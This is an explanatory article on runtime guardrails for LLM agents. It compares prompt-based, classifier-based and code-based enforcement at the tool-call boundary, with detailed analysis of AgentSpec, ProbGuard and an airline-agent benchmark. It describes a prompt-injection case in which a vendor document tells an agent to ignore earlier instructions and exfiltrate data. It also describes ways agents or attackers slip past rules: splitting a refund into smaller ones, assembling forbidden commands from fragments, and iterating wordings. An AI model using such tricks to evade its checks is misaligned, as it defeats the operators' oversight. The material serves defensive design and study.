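# Runtime enforcement of declarative safety rules on LLM agents, compared with prompt-based and classifier-based guardrails

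## How an LLM agent acts, and where a safety rule can be placed

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with access to tools. It picks an action, receives the result as more text, and picks again until it has finished the task. Companies use agents to write software, search databases, answer customers and move money. A wrong action can do more harm than a wrong sentence, so developers surround agents with guardrails, which are mechanisms outside the model's training that restrict what it says or does. Many guardrails are instructions in the model's prompt or trained models that screen text. With runtime enforcement of declarative rules, the developer writes down what the agent must not do, separately from the agent's code and prompt, and ordinary software checks each action against those rules before the action takes effect.

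### The agent loop

The model itself never executes anything, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers. It only emits requests, and other software carries them out. One run goes like this:

1. A user writes a request. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends it to the model together with the developer's instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model replies either with plain text or with a tool call, a structured request that contains a function's name and its arguments.
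3. The harness extracts the arguments and runs the function, which might query a database, send an email or pay out money.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reports that a single request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can lead to hundreds of tool calls. On each pass, the model receives one long list of items. The list includes tool results and messages, and each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority). When the agent opens a stranger's document, the text therefore enters the same input as the developer's rules.

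That arrangement makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary back. The document contains a command to ignore earlier instructions and send internal data to an outside address, and the agent may obey it.

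The gap between steps 2 and 3 is the action boundary. At this point the tool call exists as data, with a name and arguments that a program can read, but it has not yet run. Palumbo and colleagues use the term "candidate action" for a call at this stage. The developer does not always control this gap. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's software usually receives the request and the finished result together.

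### A refund rule and five calls

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that has the tool `issue_refund(order, amount, account)` and a general payment tool. The shop's rule is that a manager must approve refunds totalling more than $200 on one order. Of five proposed calls, only call A complies with the rule.

| Call | What the agent proposes | Complies? | What a checker has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
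| A | $150 on a fresh order | Yes | The amount, and that the order has no earlier refunds |
| B | $450 without approval | No | The amount, and that no approval exists |
| C | A second $150 on an order already refunded $150 | No | The order's refund history |
| D | $450 after the customer writes that a manager has approved, with no approval on record | No | The approval record, whatever the conversation contains |
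| E | $450 through the general payment tool | No | That this payment is really a refund |

Let *s* be the total already refunded on the order and *v* the new amount. The call complies if *s* + *v* ≤ 200 or if a recorded approval covers it. Call C fails because 150 + 150 = 300, although each refund alone would have complied. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of runtime guardrails, uses a similar rule in which a payments assistant may not exceed a daily cap per recipient. The monitor keeps one running total for each recipient and day.

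The refund rule suits explicit checks because every relevant fact for calls A to D is in a database. Ray contrasts the payment cap with a policy against emailing personal information to an unapproved recipient. Software can look up the recipient, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal information requires judging its meaning, and whatever makes that judgement will sometimes be wrong. A design that handles all five refund calls could still enforce the email policy badly.

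### Six places for the rule

A developer can put the refund rule in any of these places, or in several at once:

- In the prompt, the developer adds the rule as a sentence to the instructions that the model receives on every pass through the loop.
- In a dialogue script, the developer lays out the course a conversation may take, as in the flows of NeMo Guardrails, which *AgentTrust* (2026) classes as a dialogue-management layer.
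- In a filter on output text, code inspects the model's reply, for instance for forbidden phrases, before the user receives it.
- In a classifier, a trained model scores text or actions as safe or unsafe against a threshold; Llama Guard, for example, sorts chat messages by a fixed list of harms, as *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) summarises it.
- In a second LLM, the developer supplies the rules in ordinary language, and that model judges the agent's proposed action by them.
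- At the action boundary, code tests the tool call against explicit rules before the harness runs it: Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, build such rules from a trigger, a predicate and an intervention, while Palumbo and colleagues' system FORGE adds rules that depend on what happened earlier.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for agent rules, divides the loop more finely. It lists eight points, from the agent's startup to its shutdown, at which a host program can consult a policy. The action boundary is the point named `pre_tool_call`, where the policy receives the tool's name and parameters.

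### Missed violations and false blocks

A guardrail can err in two directions. It can let a forbidden action through, which is a missed violation, or stop a permitted one, which is a false block. Ray treats both as conditional probabilities:

miss rate = P(guardrail allows the action | the action breaks the rule)

false-block rate = P(guardrail blocks the action | the action complies)

The miss rate is calculated over violating calls only, and the false-block rate over compliant calls only. A guardrail that refuses every refund therefore has a miss rate of zero and a false-block rate of one, but it would still score four out of five on calls A to E. The five calls are useful for finding where a design misses violations, but they are a weak test of false blocks because only one of them is compliant.

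Ray also defines two ideals for a gate. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never stops or alters anything in a run that would have complied anyway. A simple check that refuses any `issue_refund` call above $200 allows A and stops B and D. It is not sound, because it misses C, where each amount is under the limit, and E, which uses another tool. It is not transparent, because it also blocks a $450 refund that a manager actually approved.

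### Verifiability, auditability and robustness

Error rates measure how well a guardrail performed on a set of cases. An operator will usually want to know three more things about a design.

Verifiability is how far one can establish before deployment what a guardrail will decide.

Auditability is how far an outsider can reconstruct afterwards which rule decided a case, and on what facts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly but more broadly, as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after the run. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans the agent rejected. *Auditable Agents* (2026) divides auditability into five dimensions: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy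 checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. If the shop refuses call D and the customer complains a month later, a useful record would hold the version of the rule, the $450, the order's refund total and the empty result of the approval lookup. Such records need not slow the agent much. In the feasibility test in *Auditable Agents*, checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

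Robustness is how far decisions stay correct under rewording, new situations and adversarial input. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a more general definition from an international standard, in which a robust system maintains its level of performance across a variety of circumstances. For the refund rule, those circumstances include a customer deliberately trying to get around it. The false claim in call D can be polite, in another language, or disguised as an automatic notice from the head office, and a robust guardrail refuses the $450 each time.

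### Four questions inside verifiability

Verifiability covers several separate matters, and a good answer on one can hide a bad answer on another. It helps to ask:

1. Does the rule as written match what its author meant?
2. Are the rules consistent with one another?
3. Does the engine, the software that evaluates the rules, apply them correctly?
4. Does every relevant action reach the engine?

A rule can lose part of its intended meaning when it is translated from English to code. A programmer who writes "amount above 200" has dropped the word "totalling", and call C goes through. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that this problem can persist even when a mathematically verified monitor enforces each policy exactly as written. In its example, an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. A policy requiring only that the message carry the label "Public"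 let the agent send Alice unrelated public text. The next version required that the message come from the tool that strips private fields, but it still allowed a message made by running the tool on an attacker's document. A further rule, requiring the tool's input to come from the right report, fixed this.

The refund rule also has gaps of this kind. It does not say whether a $150 refund that fails at the bank counts towards the $200 limit. Agenra counts each attempt before the tool runs, so a failed refund still uses up the quota. A customer whose first refund failed would then need a manager's approval for the retry, which the shop may or may not want. The word "approval" is also vague. Agenra checks that an approval exists and has not been used before, but not whether the person who gave it judged well, so a manager who clicks "approve" without reading satisfies the rule.

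Rules that make sense individually can conflict. The shop might also promise same-day refunds for damaged goods, in which case one rule would require it to refund a broken $450 lamp today and another would require it to wait for a manager. FORGE resolves such conflicts by blocking an action if any rule denies it. This always produces a decision, though perhaps not the one the shop would have chosen. *NOMOS* (2026) extracts rules from a written policy and, before enforcing them, applies static verification, which checks the rules without running the agent.

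Permissions can interact in ways that are harder to notice than an outright clash. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an ordered list that permits one deletion of file B and then one deletion of file A, where the monitor counts each deletion against the first permission that fits. Suppose the B permission is widened to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, that uses up the widened permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, which the original list allowed, but it can delete A a second time, which the original list forbade. The researchers' checks for this problem certified all 21 harmless revisions and none of the 30 harmful ones, but they had written the test set themselves.

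Formal proof is most useful for the engine. Agenra's core consists of functions with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The proofs don't cover the Lean compiler or the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along. They also assume that calls arrive one at a time. If an agent submitted two $150 refunds on the same order at once to a checker that handled calls simultaneously, both could pass because each could be checked against a running total of zero.

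Someone also has to decide what happens when an engine crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) made their checks fail-open, meaning that the call goes ahead when a check breaks, so that bugs in the checks do not cause new false blocks. Microsoft's specification calls for fail-closed handling, in which a broken check stops the action.

In call E, the $450 leaves through the payment tool, so even a flawless rule on `issue_refund` never checks it. More generally, a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026, *guardscope*). Shipped products have similar gaps. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and network connections available to the agent's commands, covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own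 limits.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a name for the ideal checker since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a study of how to stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

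- It must be tamper-proof, since altering the checker destroys any security that rests on it.
- The system must always invoke it; any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) treats the requirement that a monitor be small as a requirement that it can be proved correct. Its example of a Honeywell computer shows how the requirements for a monitor conflict. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that protection suspended, so the check did not always apply. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not meet the size requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000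 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

For an LLM agent, tool calls take the place of the programs and files of 1972, and the requirement that the system always invoke the monitor becomes complete mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the checker before it takes effect. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a monitor built to meet all three requirements. ARM is the only route between the model's software and the tool server, it runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and its layers follow fixed rules that a tester can examine one by one. But whether ARM is the only route depends on how it is installed. If the shop put ARM in front of `issue_refund` and left the payment tool on another connection, call E would bypass it. Anderson also acknowledged that the concept assumes, among other things, that users are reliably identified.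 The refund rule depends on this too, because somebody has to verify that an approval marked "manager" came from a manager.

### Deterministic and correct

A deterministic check always returns the same verdict for the same call and the same facts, but it is correct only if that verdict is the one the rule's author intended. People often confuse determinism with correctness when they praise rules over models. The crude check on amounts above $200 is deterministic, yet it always misses call C.

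Reddy and colleagues wrote small deterministic checks for an airline's customer-service agent. They compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution for the task, counting a block as false if the reference solution made the same call. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but only 2 of the baggage-allowance check's 42 blocks were correct. Both checks were ordinary code of the same kind and ran at the same point in the loop. When the researchers removed the baggage check from the full set, the agent's success rate rose by three percentage points. They audited only blocked calls, so the number of forbidden cancellations that got through is unknown.

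## AgentSpec: rules made of a trigger, a predicate and an intervention

AgentSpec is a small language for writing checks at the action boundary. Wang and colleagues, of Singapore Management University, released it in 2025 and published it in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. Their motivating example is an agent that can move money. A user asks it to send $100 to Bob, who is normally the user's son. A new colleague might also be called Bob, so the user wants the agent to check before it pays anyone outside the family. The AgentSpec rule for this is short:

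```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a transfer, AgentSpec checks the condition `!is_to_family_member`, where `!` means "not". If the recipient is outside the family, the agent pauses until the user confirms the transfer.

### The grammar, and what it leaves to Python

A rule has a name followed by three parts. The trigger is an event, which can be general (an action is about to run, the state has changed, the agent has finished) or specific to a domain, such as `pour` for a household robot or `red_light_detected` for a car. The check is a list of predicates, any of which the rule's author can negate. The `enforce` part lists one or more interventions.

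Formally, a rule is a triple *r* = (*η*, *P*, *E*), where *η* is the triggering event, *P* a set of predicates and *E* a sequence of interventions. Let *u* be the user's request and *τ* the trajectory, meaning the record of states and actions so far. When *η* occurs, a violation of the rule exists if

*p*(*u*, *τ*) = true for every *p* in *P*.

The predicates therefore describe the forbidden situation, and an author who forgets this can reverse a rule by mistake. Without its exclamation mark, the rule above would pause every payment to the family and allow every payment to a stranger. A rule fires only when all its predicates are true. The language has no "or", so an author who needs one writes two rules or puts the alternatives inside a single predicate. If the check list is empty, the rule fires every time its trigger occurs.

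Predicates in AgentSpec are Python functions that return true or false. They handle any arithmetic or record lookups, since the rule language itself can't. This keeps the rule file readable but limits what a reader can learn from it. A reviewer can tell from `!is_to_family_member` what the author meant, but has to read and test the Python to find out whether the function picks out the right Bob. Wang and colleagues offer no proofs about the predicates or the engine, so verifying an AgentSpec rule means using the usual methods for checking code.

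### Three hooks and four interventions

AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. It intercepts the function that drives LangChain's loop at three points:

- before an action runs;
- after an action has returned a result;
- when the agent declares the task finished.

Only the hook that runs before an action can prevent it. A rule that fires on the result can still change what the agent does next, but by then an email or payment, for example, has already been sent. Tools that run on the model provider's servers can bypass all three hooks.

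Once a rule fires, AgentSpec has four possible interventions:

- `stop` discards the proposed action and ends the agent's run.
- `user_inspection` shows the user the situation. The action goes ahead if the user permits it, and otherwise the run ends.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance, with set parameters.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model that it has violated the rule, and the model plans a corrective action.

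Once a rule fires, `stop` and `invoke_action` are deterministic, but the outcome of `user_inspection` depends on a person and the outcome of `llm_self_examine` depends on a language model. A rule that uses `llm_self_examine` can therefore leave the final decision to the model that caused the problem, even if the rule file looks like a list of fixed prohibitions.

The `stop` intervention ends the whole run, so a customer who asked for a refund and a delivery date gets neither. Self-examination is the built-in way to refuse one action and let the agent continue with the rest, but it gives the model a chance to work around the rule. If the model learns that $450 is over the limit, it might propose three refunds of $150 instead. AgentSpec checks the new proposals too, but only a predicate that adds up refunds would catch them.

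AgentSpec's semantics do not define what happens when rules conflict. Every intervention of every rule that fires is applied, and although the interventions within a rule are ordered, the rules have no order or priority. For the broken $450 lamp, one rule would stop the refund and another would invoke it. The refund is paid only if its rule is applied first, because `stop` ends the run. An implementer has to choose an order, and that choice does not appear in the rules.

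FORGE avoids the problem by letting any denial take precedence. In *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance into agent systems, the people who write the specification declare precedence in it, and any conflict they did not foresee goes to a higher authority. *SARC* explicitly rules out letting an LLM resolve the conflict silently at runtime.

The definitions are also unclear about whether the original action still runs after `invoke_action`. A car should keep driving after a rule switches on its hazard lights in fog, but the original payment must not go through when a rule diverts a refund to a manager. A refund rule should therefore not rely on either reading.

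### The refund rule in AgentSpec

A first attempt at the shop's rule has a trigger on the refund tool and two predicates:

```
rule @refund_limit
trigger issue_refund
check
  amount_above(200)
  !has_recorded_approval
enforce stop
end
```

This allows call A, stops call B and lets a $450 refund through if a manager really has approved it. But it misses call C, the second $150, because `amount_above` ignores earlier refunds. Call C needs a different predicate, `order_total_above(200)`, whose Python might look like this:

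```
def order_total_above(limit, call):
    earlier = refunds.total_for(call.order)
    return earlier + call.amount > limit
```

The function returns true for call C and also for call B, where the earlier total is zero, so the author can replace `amount_above` with it.

AgentSpec gives predicates access to the trajectory, so a function could compute the earlier total by adding up the refunds in the current conversation, but it would miss a refund from last week. A database lookup covers both. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) classes AgentSpec with systems that evaluate predicates on individual tool calls, and argues that policies spanning several steps call for monitoring the whole sequence. AgentSpec can enforce such a policy if someone programs the history into a predicate, as in this example, but the language has no built-in way to express "earlier", "in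 total" or "at most once".

The outcome of call D, in which the customer writes that a manager has approved the refund, depends on how the rule author implements `has_recorded_approval`. A function that queries the approval database finds no approval, and the rule stops the refund. A function that searches the conversation for the word "approved" would allow the $450 refund, even though the rule file would be identical.

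Call E does not set off the trigger. The shop would have to add a rule on the general payment tool, with a predicate that checks whether a payment is really a refund.

The `user_inspection` intervention from the bank-transfer rule at the start of this section would not protect the shop here, because the user of a customer-service agent is the customer, who would confirm the refund. The shop needs either `stop` or an `invoke_action` that sends a request to a manager. With `invoke_action`, it also needs some assurance that the original refund does not run.

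### Risky code: where the figure of 90% comes from

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code-writing agents, simulated household robots and a self-driving system. The code test used RedCode-Exec, the part of the *RedCode* benchmark that measures whether agents will run risky programs. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases in 25 categories, such as installing untrusted software or reading sensitive files. The researchers took 30 cases per category, 750 in all, and wrote 25 rules that fired when the agent was about to run a Python program. They played the role of the user who inspects flagged programs, and let a program run if they judged it harmless.

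The agent proposed 422 programs. It refused some requests outright, including all 30 that asked it to delete sensitive files. Adding up the published results by category gives this picture:

| Categories | Programs proposed | Flagged by a rule | Let through by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing default case; duplicate key | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Side-channel vulnerability | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Listing sensitive files; writing risky content; monitoring the system; unsafe deserialisation | 63 | 58 | 58 |
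| The other 18 | 276 | 272 | 0 |
| All 25 | 422 | 333 | 58 |

The paper's abstract reports that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases, but 333 out of 422 is 79%. The higher figure requires leaving out the 58 programs in the top row's two categories. This is fair, because when the researchers read those programs, they found that the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for, so there was nothing to flag. Without them, the result is 333 out of 364, or 91%.

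However, the 333 flagged programs include another 58 that the inspectors considered harmless and did not stop (the equal numbers are a coincidence). It is odd to count these as unsafe executions that AgentSpec prevented. Excluding them leaves 275 out of 306, just under 90%.

Outside the top row, 31 programs went unflagged. The results do not show how many of these were harmful, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. Twenty-two of the 31 were in the side-channel category, where a program leaks a secret through something like the time it takes to compare two passwords. Such a comparison looks much like any other in the source code.

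False alarms were more common than the headline result suggests. At least 116 of the proposed programs were harmless, counting the 58 that inspectors let through and the 58 without the requested flaw. The rules flagged half of these 116. Even if all 31 doubtful programs were also harmless, the rules would have flagged 39% of the harmless programs. All of these programs came from an agent responding to risky requests. The researchers did not test ordinary coding work, where the rate could be very different.

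All 24 flagged programs in the deserialisation category were false alarms. Python's `pickle` module can turn stored data back into objects, but decoding data from an untrusted source can run hidden code. In the example that Wang and colleagues describe, the program decoded fixed data written into its own code. The rule flagged the dangerous operation even though the input was harmless, so a person had to check it. An expert who knows the benchmark will do this well, but ordinary users are a weaker safeguard because they may approve almost anything they are shown.

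### Household robots and cars

For household robots, the researchers used SafeAgentBench, which pairs dangerous instructions, such as pouring a mug of water onto a laptop, with harmless ones, such as pouring it onto a houseplant. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous tasks, and one rule about pouring covered 96 of them. That rule fires on the `pour` action and stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet.

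Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous tasks in nine of the ten hazard categories. In the tenth, liquid and spill damage, it carried out none. With the rules on, the rate was 0% in all ten. The robot also completed about 7% fewer safe tasks with the rules on, as its success rate fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

This is the most convincing of the three experiments, partly because it measures both kinds of error. Robots also suit this sort of rule because their actions come from a short, fixed vocabulary (find, pick, open, pour). A rule on `pour` covers all pouring, whereas a Python program can delete a file in many ways. Listing the objects that may get wet also helps, because the robot won't pour water on an appliance the rule's author didn't think of, though it may refuse to water a plant missing from the list.

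In the driving experiment, AgentSpec controlled Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in eight scenarios where the car had previously broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck. With the rules on, every run complied. One rule fires when the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away and then sets the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

The perfect score is weak evidence about LLM agents. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no LLM, as *ProbGuard* (2025), a later paper from the same group, points out. The rules and scenarios both came from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing the same driving failures, and two of AgentSpec's three authors had worked on it. The experiment shows that AgentSpec can express and apply known repairs.

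AgentSpec's checks added little delay. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 for the robot, while the agents' runs lasted 25.4 and 9.82 seconds. Asking a person or an LLM what to do next takes far longer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and enforcement methods, found AgentSpec to be the only runtime system in its comparison with a confirmed overhead of milliseconds per rule.

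### Rules written by a language model

The researchers also tried having OpenAI o1, a reasoning model from 2024, write the rules. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules. For household robots and code, o1 also received a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and the researchers tested its rules on the rest. It received no example cases for driving.

The resulting rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented the violation in five of the eight driving scenarios. For household robots, the paper uses the figure 95.56% in two different ways. In the abstract, it is the rules' precision (the share of stopped cases that were dangerous), and recall (the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped) is 70.96%. In the results, 95.56% is the recall.

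These cannot both be right. With 225 dangerous cases in the test set, the rules missed about 10 on one reading and about 65 on the other. The arithmetic slightly favors a recall of 95.56%, because stopping 215 of the 225 cases rounds to that figure, while no whole number of cases gives 70.96%. But the researchers' discussion of what the rules failed to catch fits 70.96% better. Until this is cleared up, the 95.56% figure is not enough to claim a miss rate of under 5%.

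Some of the rules o1 wrote were too narrow. Asked to protect critical configuration files, it listed only the files in its examples and left similar ones unprotected. A rule against misplacing a lighted candle did not check whether the robot was picking one up, and another rule did not treat putting a kettle full of wine on a stove as unsafe. For driving in fog or rain, o1 applied the speed limit only to the fast lane.

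Other rules were too broad. A vague guideline against pouring liquids became a ban on all pouring, including watering houseplants. o1's rule for avoiding collisions made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the car's following distance smoothly.

Current models write far better code than o1 did, so the narrow rules would probably improve if someone repeated the experiment. The pouring ban is a different sort of mistake, because the guideline did not say which pouring was acceptable and a stronger model would still have to guess. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements and intend users to review generated rules before approving them. NOMOS, which compiles whole written policies into rules, adds automatic checks at this stage.

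### How well the results carry over

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) objects that enforcement systems, including AgentSpec, each come with their own benchmark. This is a little unfair to AgentSpec, since other groups built RedCode and SafeAgentBench. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. They tried to limit overfitting by developing rules on a tenth of the cases and testing on the rest. That split tests whether a rule for reverse shells catches other reverse shells, but not what happens when an agent does something harmful that nobody has described, which matters because a developer protecting a real system has no list of the 25 things that will go wrong.

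The requests in the code test were also openly risky, and nobody was trying to write a program that would evade the rules. Evasion is easy because the predicates work on source text. One example predicate in the paper looks for `os.system("rm")`, a command that deletes files. A simple text search would miss a program that called a different deletion function or assembled the letters "rm" from two pieces.

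Matching text also causes false alarms. Another rule flags any program that both contacts a website outside an approved list and prints something, even if the printed text didn't come from the website. The researchers acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate, but they consider the simple version good enough as a first safeguard. It may well be enough for an honest agent that makes mistakes, but an attacker who controls a web page the agent reads can try many wordings until one gets past the rule.

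Tool calls with structured arguments are much less vulnerable to this trick. The amount in `issue_refund` is a number, so rewording can't make 450 less than 200. The paper's transfer example is such a call, but none of its three experiments tested an agent that handles money or customer records.

Other researchers have since used AgentSpec as a baseline, with results that depend heavily on the rules they gave it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) ran it with three default rules, against deleting files, sending data out in web requests and opening system files. The study was meant to detect agents that drifted from their role or rewrote their goals. None of the three rules tests for this, so a poor score in such a comparison reflects the choice of rules more than the AgentSpec language.

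*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests the rules more fairly. In this test, the rules blocked any action that changed something belonging to a person or account the user's task had not authorised. They caught essentially every prompt injection that led the agent to attempt a forbidden action. But rules written for one set of tasks, such as banking, caught almost nothing when applied to another, such as travel, because they name particular tools and approved recipients. The paper's own detector, which relies on signals inside the model, scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on task sets it had not been trained on.

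This matters little to a shop with one refund agent, since it wants a rule about its own refund tool. A company with forty different agents would have to write and maintain forty sets of rules. If it added a tool and forgot to write a rule for it, AgentSpec would provide no protection for that tool.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* advises developers not to rely on action-level enforcement alone, citing evidence that an agent may not finish its task safely even when its unsafe steps are blocked. The code experiment counted flagged programs but did not track task outcomes.

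### ProbGuard: stepping in before the violation

AgentSpec intervenes just before an action. That is early enough to stop a refund, because no money has left yet, but some harms don't come from any single wrong action. For example, a robot might turn on the stove, go to fetch a plate from another room and get held up there while the danger grows. An AgentSpec rule could forbid leaving the kitchen while the stove is on, but it would also stop a robot that would have come straight back.

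*ProbGuard* criticises AgentSpec on this point and estimates the probability of a violation in advance. It works as follows:

1. The developer picks a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false is one state.
2. The developer runs the agent repeatedly and counts how often each state follows each other state.
3. ProbGuard turns the counts into probabilities. If the agent was in state *i* a total of *n*ᵢ times and went to state *j* on *n*ᵢⱼ of them, the estimate is (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*), where *k* is the number of next states that are possible. The added 1 gives a small probability to steps that are possible but did not occur in the runs. Impossible steps get zero.
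4. While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold *θ*.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of each next step depend only on the current state. Suppose a robot with the stove on turns it off 70% of the time and leaves the kitchen 30% of the time. Once it has left, it returns in time in half of cases and causes a hazard in the other half. Let *K* be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and *L* the probability from outside. Then

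*K* = 0.7 + 0.3*L* and *L* = 0.5*K*,

which gives *K* ≈ 0.82 and *L* ≈ 0.41. With *θ* = 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene while the robot was still standing at the stove. With *θ* = 0.7, it would wait until the robot had left.

An intervention can end the run, or it can add a warning to the model's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the predicted risk. The warning is only advice, much like AgentSpec's self-examination, and the model remains free to ignore it. The researchers tried both on household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

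| Intervention | *θ* | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| End the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| End the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| End the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| End the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Ending the run makes the robot safe mostly by preventing it from completing tasks. At the strictest setting, it completes about one in ten. The warning works much better, leaving about as many tasks completed as ending the run at *θ* = 0.3, with half the unsafe outcomes. Still, one run in seven had an unsafe outcome despite the warnings, which would be far too many for a robot near a real stove.

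ProbGuard's headline result in the driving tests, again on Apollo, is a warning up to 38.66 seconds before a violation. But that was at *θ* = 0.7, where it also raised an alarm on every safe drive in the test. At 0.5 it did so on 75% of them. Only *θ* = 0.3 produced no false alarms, and at that setting the warning times in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, with three under a second. The monitor itself takes about 0.1 seconds to run, so a 0.01-second warning is too short to be useful.

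ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee, but the experiments did not meet its conditions. With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe will be within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. This takes 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household robot. The researchers used 30 per scenario or task, and they say they were testing usefulness, not certifying the models. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not help if the chosen predicates left out something important, such as how long the robot has already been away.

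The paper also presents ProbGuard as a way to avoid AgentSpec's hand-written rules, but a developer still has to define the states, the possible steps and the safety requirement. This took about 200 lines of Python for the household robot and 250 for the car. The paper reports that ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than AgentSpec in a direct comparison, but it gives no rate of unsafe outcomes for AgentSpec on the same tasks. So it is still untested whether prediction prevents more harm than a well-written rule at the action boundary.

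## An airline's policy as a prompt and as code: what changes when the same rule is enforced

Instead of writing a rule in AgentSpec, a developer can state it in the prompt, which takes a minute and needs no enforcement engine. To measure what code adds, Reddy and colleagues took an airline's customer-service agent whose prompt already contained the airline's whole policy, then enforced a few of the same rules in code at the action boundary.

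### How a rule in the prompt works

A prompted policy is ordinary text in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The model generates its reply one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the whole input, including the policy, the customer's messages, the tool results and the model's own earlier replies. Training makes models give extra weight to system instructions, so a policy in the prompt makes compliant tool calls more likely.

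When the policy is only in the prompt, nothing checks the finished tool call against it. If the model writes an `issue_refund` call with the amount 450, the harness runs it, even if the policy forbids that amount. The model therefore follows a prompted rule with some probability, and other text in the input can change that probability.

### An airline whose tools accept forbidden changes

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations, with a second LLM playing the customer. Its airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that change it. Scoring depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

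The tools don't enforce the policy. `cancel_reservation` checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid cancellation. The policy document contains two warnings that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out.

A silent policy violation is a well-formed tool call that breaks the policy and changes the database but returns no error, so in the log it looks like a successful request. When GPT-4o mini ran the airline tasks, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. That is an upper limit on the share of silent violations, because it also includes ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight.

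τ²-bench also measures consistency, using a quantity called pass^*k*. This is the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* trials on a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. An agent that succeeds in three trials out of five scores 0.6 for *k* = 1, 0.3 for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 5. For a company with thousands of customers, the higher values of *k* are the more informative ones. GPT-4o mini scored 29.6% for *k* = 1 and 8.0% for *k* = 5, so it got only four of the 50 tasks right every time.

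### Four gates

Reddy and colleagues call their checks gates. A gate is a function

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

It runs before a tool that changes the database, calls no model and changes nothing itself. The gates run in a fixed order, and the first one to reject a call stops it. The agent then receives the reason in place of a tool result and can plan again, much as with AgentSpec's self-examination. The main experiment used four:

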